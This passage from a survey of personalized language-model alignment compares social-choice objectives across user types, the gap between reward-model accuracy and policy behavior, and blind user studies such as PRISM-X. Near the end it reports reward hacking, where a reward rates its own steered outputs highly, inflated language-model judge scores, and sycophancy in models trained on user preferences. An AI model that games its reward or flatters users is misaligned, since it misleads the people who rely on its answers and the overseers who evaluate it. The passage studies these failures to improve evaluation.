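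More worryingly, EM-DPO failed to find the three classes, even with about 430 training judgments per annotator. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators in one type, and min-max regret can't protect a group that the clustering has missed. Ferrara and colleagues explain the 61 percent, which has a margin of 33 points either way, as a side effect of mixing in a policy with the opposite bias. They used their own implementation of EM-DPO on a small model, so the original might do better.

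Their method also has an undetermined constant. The votes show how biased each annotator is relative to the others, but not how much of a preference they all share is bias and how much is a judgment of quality. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative choice that the labels can't determine.

### Whose claim counts

An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that every objective for learning from preferences contains a rule for combining them, whether or not its designers intended one. The disagreement between A and C is therefore also moral.

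Someone who cares most about the worst-off will favor max-min reward. C may get little from the model for reasons outside C's control, such as the model writing C's dialect badly, and A has reward to spare. But A may have to give up a lot for a small gain to C. Compared with always giving M, the max-min policy raises C's reward by 0.075 and lowers A's by 1.125, fifteen times as much. The case for max-min is most convincing when a reward of zero has a real meaning, such as that the answer didn't solve the user's problem at all.

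Someone who wants to maximize total benefit would always give S when A and C are equally common, because A gains 0.5 points and C loses only 0.3 when S replaces M. This view counts everyone's gains equally, so the choice depends on how many users are in each group. Someone with this view would always give M if C made up between 62.5 and 93.75 percent of users, and always give D above that. But when the groups are equal, C gets nothing, and may get nothing on every similar prompt.

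Type A can also complain that it gets a worse policy because of C's tastes. Under the max-min policy, A scores 1.625 points below the best it could have had, mainly because C is so hard to please. Philosophers call this the problem of expensive tastes. Min-max regret addresses this complaint because it measures what each type gives up. C can reply that a low score may come from a disability, or from a model trained mostly on other people's writing, rather than from taste. Comparisons don't reveal the cause.

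Shirali and colleagues prefer the average as a default but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. An and Du say it is an open problem who should set such weights and how others could challenge them. In this example, always giving M may be the easiest policy to defend to both types, because each gets 75 percent of its best possible reward. A developer could arrive at this policy by rescaling each type's scores to run from 0 to 1 before applying max-min, but that would give C's mild preferences as much weight as A's strong ones.

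## Testing whether the behavior fits the user

All of these objectives use learned scores, so a policy can score well while writing responses its users don't want. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy, but two recent studies disagree about how well accuracy predicts the behavior of a policy trained with that model.

### Why an accurate reward can give poor behavior

Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, but the policy also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose a reward model gives type A scores of 0.2 for S, 0.15 for M and 0 for D. It orders every pair correctly, but with β at 0.5 the policy trained on it barely moves from the reference model and earns 1.30. Another reward model has the right scale but swaps the scores of S and M. It gets one pair in three wrong, yet the policy trained on it earns 1.61.

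A developer who noticed the small scores could lower β. In a related result, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if its scores vary little over the responses the policy writes. The same reward can vary a lot over one language model's responses and very little over another's.

Accuracy also covers only the responses in the test set, while optimization pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, like the one-word answers in the earlier example. If the reward model guides decoding token by token, it also has to score unfinished text. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024), reward models trained on partial responses guided generation better than ARGS and Controlled Decoding did.

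Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how closely reward-model accuracy and policy behavior are linked without personalization. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the truth for judging the other nine. Kendall's coefficient between accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO. This coefficient is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. The setup favored a strong link because the reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, yet some with similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

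How well accuracy predicted performance also depended on the test pairs. Comparing middling responses with poor ones gave the best predictions for best-of-N, while comparing very good responses with middling ones gave the best predictions for PPO, which pushes the policy further.

### Three measures that barely agree

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of measuring whether a personalized reward works, including reward-model accuracy and *policy accuracy*. Policy accuracy is how often the full scoring rule used during generation correctly orders the responses in a user's held-out comparisons. For reward-guided decoding, that rule adds up the decoder's scores for all the tokens in a response.

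The full rule and the reward can rank two responses differently because the full rule also includes the reference model's log-probabilities. In the toy case with λ at 2, type B's reward is 4 points higher for D than for S. If the reference model wrote S 100 times as often as D, its log-probability would be 4.6 higher for S, and the full rule would wrongly rank S above D.

The third measure compares what the system writes with what the user wrote for the same prompt. It is the only one of the three that uses generated text.

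Rezk and colleagues first used the TL;DR summaries, with a 135-million-parameter reward model and language models of three sizes. They tuned λ separately for each trained reward because even the same algorithm could produce rewards of different magnitudes. The table gives the range of policy accuracy across the three language models.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
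| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0–81.1% |
| A small separate network per user | 76.8% | 50.0–55.1% |
| One reward for all | 73.7% | 58.8–60.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 59.8–60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7–49.7% |
| No reward | – | 61.6–64.6% |

LoRe did well on both accuracy and policy accuracy, and PReF did badly on both, so accuracy identifies the extremes here, but it doesn't reliably rank the methods between them. The separate networks beat variational preference learning by 8 points on accuracy but lost to it by 5 to 10 points on policy accuracy. Across all methods, Kendall's coefficient between the two measures was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger ones. A value of 0.08 means that the method with higher accuracy also has higher policy accuracy in about 54 percent of pairs. These coefficients are rough because only eight methods have both figures.

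Only LoRe beat the unsteered language model, which uses no reward. The comparison is a little unfair because the printed formula for the unsteered model divides by response length and the one for the steered model doesn't. This puts steering at a disadvantage on pairs where the user prefers the longer response.

On PRISM, a single reward model shared by all users was the most accurate, at 77.9 percent, while the personalized methods ranged from 52.8 to 74.3 percent. These figures use one test comparison for each of 139 users. On the full test set, the shared model still led, but by only 1.8 points (64.5 percent against PReF's 62.7). Reward-model accuracy was again only weakly correlated with policy accuracy, with Kendall's coefficients of 0.17 to 0.29.

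Some of the personalized methods may have been at a disadvantage. Rezk and colleagues had to alter PReF so that it could score single responses, and they trained LoRe without the pretrained reward model that the original can start from. They also report that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its published PRISM results.

### Comparing with what the user wrote

For the third measure, Rezk and colleagues built *Pref-LaMP*, a dataset of researchers' abstracts and titles. In each comparison, the preferred response is the researcher's own title and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. The system reads an abstract and writes a title. ROUGE-1 then scores that title by how many words it shares with the researcher's own.

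The alternative to a reward in this test is to put eight examples of the user's past choices in the prompt, picked either at random or for their similarity to the new abstract.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 7B | ROUGE-1, 0.5B | ROUGE-1, 3B | ROUGE-1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | – | – | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| One reward for all | 85.0% | 69.1% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
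| One reward for all, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 31.4 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Variational preference learning | 43.6% | 67.8% | 31.0 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 38.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Similar examples in the prompt | – | – | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples in the prompt worked better than every reward-guided method, and at 7 billion the lead was 2.9 points. At half a billion parameters, examples made the titles slightly worse, probably because such a small model can't make much use of them.

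Neither kind of accuracy predicted the quality of the titles. The reward averaged over tokens had the highest policy accuracy, but steering with it produced worse titles than not steering at all. LoRe and the shared reward differed by 19 points in reward-model accuracy, yet their ROUGE-1 scores differed by at most 0.03 points at every size. So most of the decoder's effect probably didn't depend on which of these rewards it used.

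A researcher's earlier titles reflect the vocabulary of the field as well as the researcher's style, so the success of these examples doesn't prove that the model learned the style. Similar titles by someone else might have helped nearly as much, as strangers' records did in the replacement test by Liu and colleagues. Pref-LaMP's results don't include that comparison.

They are also weak evidence about trained policies. The only one tested came from P-DPO, which uses DPO to train a language model together with a few soft tokens for each user. It scored 40.7, compared with 40.3 for the untrained half-billion-parameter model. P-GenRM provides better evidence for training policies, because outside judges preferred its trained policies to untrained ones.

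### A more favorable result

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for covering these points and the second kind about 1.5. They also rated the second kind somewhat less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 against about 4.9, so the pairs don't differ only in personal fit.

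The best reward model ordered 75.9 percent of the pairs correctly in its best subject area. Given the user's list of preferences, the same model ordered 98 to 99 percent correctly, so the pairs are clear once the preferences are known. The reward models normally had no information about the user, but they beat chance because most people would want many of the listed points, such as practical advice. Adding the user's raw history generally made the models less accurate, while adding a trained model's guess at the list usually recovered the lost accuracy.

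Ma, Gao and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts behavior by using each of six general reward models with a half-billion-parameter language model in two ways, best-of-16 and PPO. A larger language model graded the answers against the users' lists. The paper calls the correlation between these grades and benchmark accuracy strong. One of its measures, which gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, is 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO.

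A high score on that measure is easy to get with only six models. Any ranking that puts the best model first scores at least 0.90, regardless of the order of the other five. Spearman's rank correlation, which counts all six positions, is only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A random ranking would do at least as well about a third of the time for best-of-16 and a quarter of the time for PPO. The least accurate reward model, with 54 percent accuracy, came second in both tests.

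The PPO results were also erratic. Several policies ended up worse than the model they started from. One scored 0.007 on arts questions, where the untrained model scored 0.123. Training had no KL penalty, and this looks like the over-optimization that such a penalty is meant to prevent.

### What could reconcile the two studies

The disagreement shrinks when both results are compared on Kendall's coefficient. The rankings published in Personalized RewardBench give 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO, close to the 0.08 to 0.31 that Rezk and colleagues call weak. The results still differ for generated text, where the coefficient between reward-model accuracy and ROUGE-1 on Pref-LaMP was slightly negative, at −0.15 to −0.11.

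How the system used the reward may explain part of this. Ma, Gao and colleagues scored only finished responses, as reward models are trained to do, while Rezk and colleagues scored every fragment. But scoring whole responses didn't help when Ma, Zhang and Zhao used a general reward model to choose among 64 paper titles. ROUGE-L was 3.8 points lower than with a single sample. And GenARM, a reward model built to score single tokens, still did worse than no steering on Pref-LaMP with a 3-billion-parameter model.

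The rejected answers probably matter more. In Pref-LaMP, the rejected title comes from another paper, so a reward can reach 85 percent by checking whether a title fits the abstract, without learning anything about the researcher. Such a reward adds little during generation because the language model already writes relevant titles. In Personalized RewardBench, the rejected answer omits things the user wanted, and the grader checks generated answers for those same things, so the test pairs are much closer to the measure of behavior than in Pref-LaMP.

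Paper titles also leave little room for personal taste, because the abstract determines most of the words. Ma, Zhang and Zhao found that the benefit of choosing among more samples leveled off early for short texts but kept growing for long answers. The ranking of methods also changes with the task. Variational preference learning produced the worst titles at 7 billion parameters, but it outperformed LoRe and PReF on all three datasets when used to pick among 64 finished explanations of recommendations.

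Model size explains why examples in the prompt start to perform better at 3 billion parameters, but not why the correlations are weak at every size Rezk and colleagues tried. Ma, Gao and colleagues used only one small policy, so their results can't show whether size matters.

Personalized RewardBench also can't show that a more accurate *type-conditioned* reward leads to more personal behavior. Its six reward models would pick the same answer for every user who asked the same question, so the correlation applies only to general rewards.

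### A test with the users themselves

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) tested trained policies on the people they were trained for. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was the generic Llama-3.1-8B. Another had a description of the participant in its prompt and was a 70B model in half the cases. The other two were 8B models trained on PRISM choices, one with ordinary DPO on everyone's choices and one with P-DPO and ten soft tokens for each user.

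| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the generic model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with the user's own soft tokens | 31.8% | +5.8 |

The personalized model scored 5.8 points higher than the generic model on a 100-point scale. The model trained on pooled choices achieved three quarters of that gain, so knowing the individual added 1.5 points. If the personalized model had been compared only with the generic one, all 5.8 points would have seemed to come from personalization.

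The poor result for prompting is consistent with Pref-LaMP, because these prompts contained demographic details or a summary rather than examples of past choices. The prompted models also gave the shortest answers. For each additional 100 characters in the first reply, the odds that a participant chose it were 57% higher. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found no significant penalty for prompting in the participants' choices and rankings, while the personalized model kept an advantage over the generic one.

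### A test procedure

A developer should report results for every type separately, because a rising average can hide a loss for a rare type. This risk is realistic because *PAFO* (2026) reports much lower reward-model accuracy for minority users even with personalized rewards. The developer should also run safety tests for each type, since *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that personalization could worsen safety by up to 20 percent.

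The system then needs two baselines. Comparing it with a model trained on the same data without any information about the user shows how much of the gain comes from the extra training. Comparing it with an ordinary model that has examples of the user's choices in its prompt shows whether the type-conditioned reward is worth its complexity.

Removing the user's information only after training can overstate how much it helps, so the system also needs to be compared with a rival trained without it. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pass a user's past articles to a fixed language model that sorted news into categories. The history appeared to add 4.8 points of accuracy when they hid it only at test time, but only 2.3 points when they compared the system with a network trained without history. The rest of the apparent gain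 arose because the first system had learned to rely on the history and did worse without it.

Giving the system another user's type tests whether it uses the type. If the output doesn't change, either the policy doesn't use z or the types don't differ on those prompts. Ma, Zhang and Zhao gave each user someone else's parameters or examples in five personalized methods and their own ranker, and ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008. The candidate responses already reflected the user's profile, so the personalized reward had almost nothing to add.

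A large drop also needs careful interpretation, because a stranger's history differs from the user's in subject as well as taste. Romanova and colleagues found that replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points, while using a similar user's lowered it by 3.6. An artificial history, built from other people's articles to match the user's in category and wording, lowered it by only 0.9. For users absent from training, their own history scored 0.65 points higher than a similar user's, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The most informative swap therefore replaces a new user's choices with those of someone who asked about the same subjects but chose differently.

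The reward that the system optimized should not also be used to judge its responses. When Rezk and colleagues used each reward to compare its own steered titles with unsteered ones, GenARM scored the steered titles higher every time with the 3-billion-parameter model, although the unsteered ones were closer to what the researchers had written. An independent judge would expose this kind of reward hacking.

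A language model makes an imperfect independent judge. In *APM* (2026), telling a model to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it information about anyone, raised a judge's personalization score by 369 percent. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a judge preferred the unpersonalized response 62.5 percent of the time when it couldn't see the user's profile and 54.8 percent of the time when it could. Scrambling the profile removed 57 percent of that shift. Specific criteria for each user help, but the developer still has to check the judge against human raters. Ma, Gao and colleagues' judge agreed with human raters on 97.5 percent of their pairs, but the options in each pair were designed to differ sharply.

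The last test needs real users to compare the systems on their own requests without knowing which is which. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that the usual simulated users and language-model judges may make systems look better than they are. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language-model judges did no better than always guessing the more common answer when predicting what users of a research assistant would like.

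Simulations are still useful for ranking systems roughly. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o played each participant, held its own conversations, and recovered the average order of the four models. But its rankings agreed only slightly with those of individual participants, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.11, or 0.22 when it read the participant's real conversations. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed at only 0.57, so that is a fairer upper limit than 1 for judging the simulation.

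Real users can also reward sycophancy. The models trained on PRISM choices were more sycophantic than the untrained ones, and participants rated more sycophantic replies higher even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. A blind comparison should therefore include a separate check for false agreement, and some users should return after weeks of use to say whether the advice helped them.
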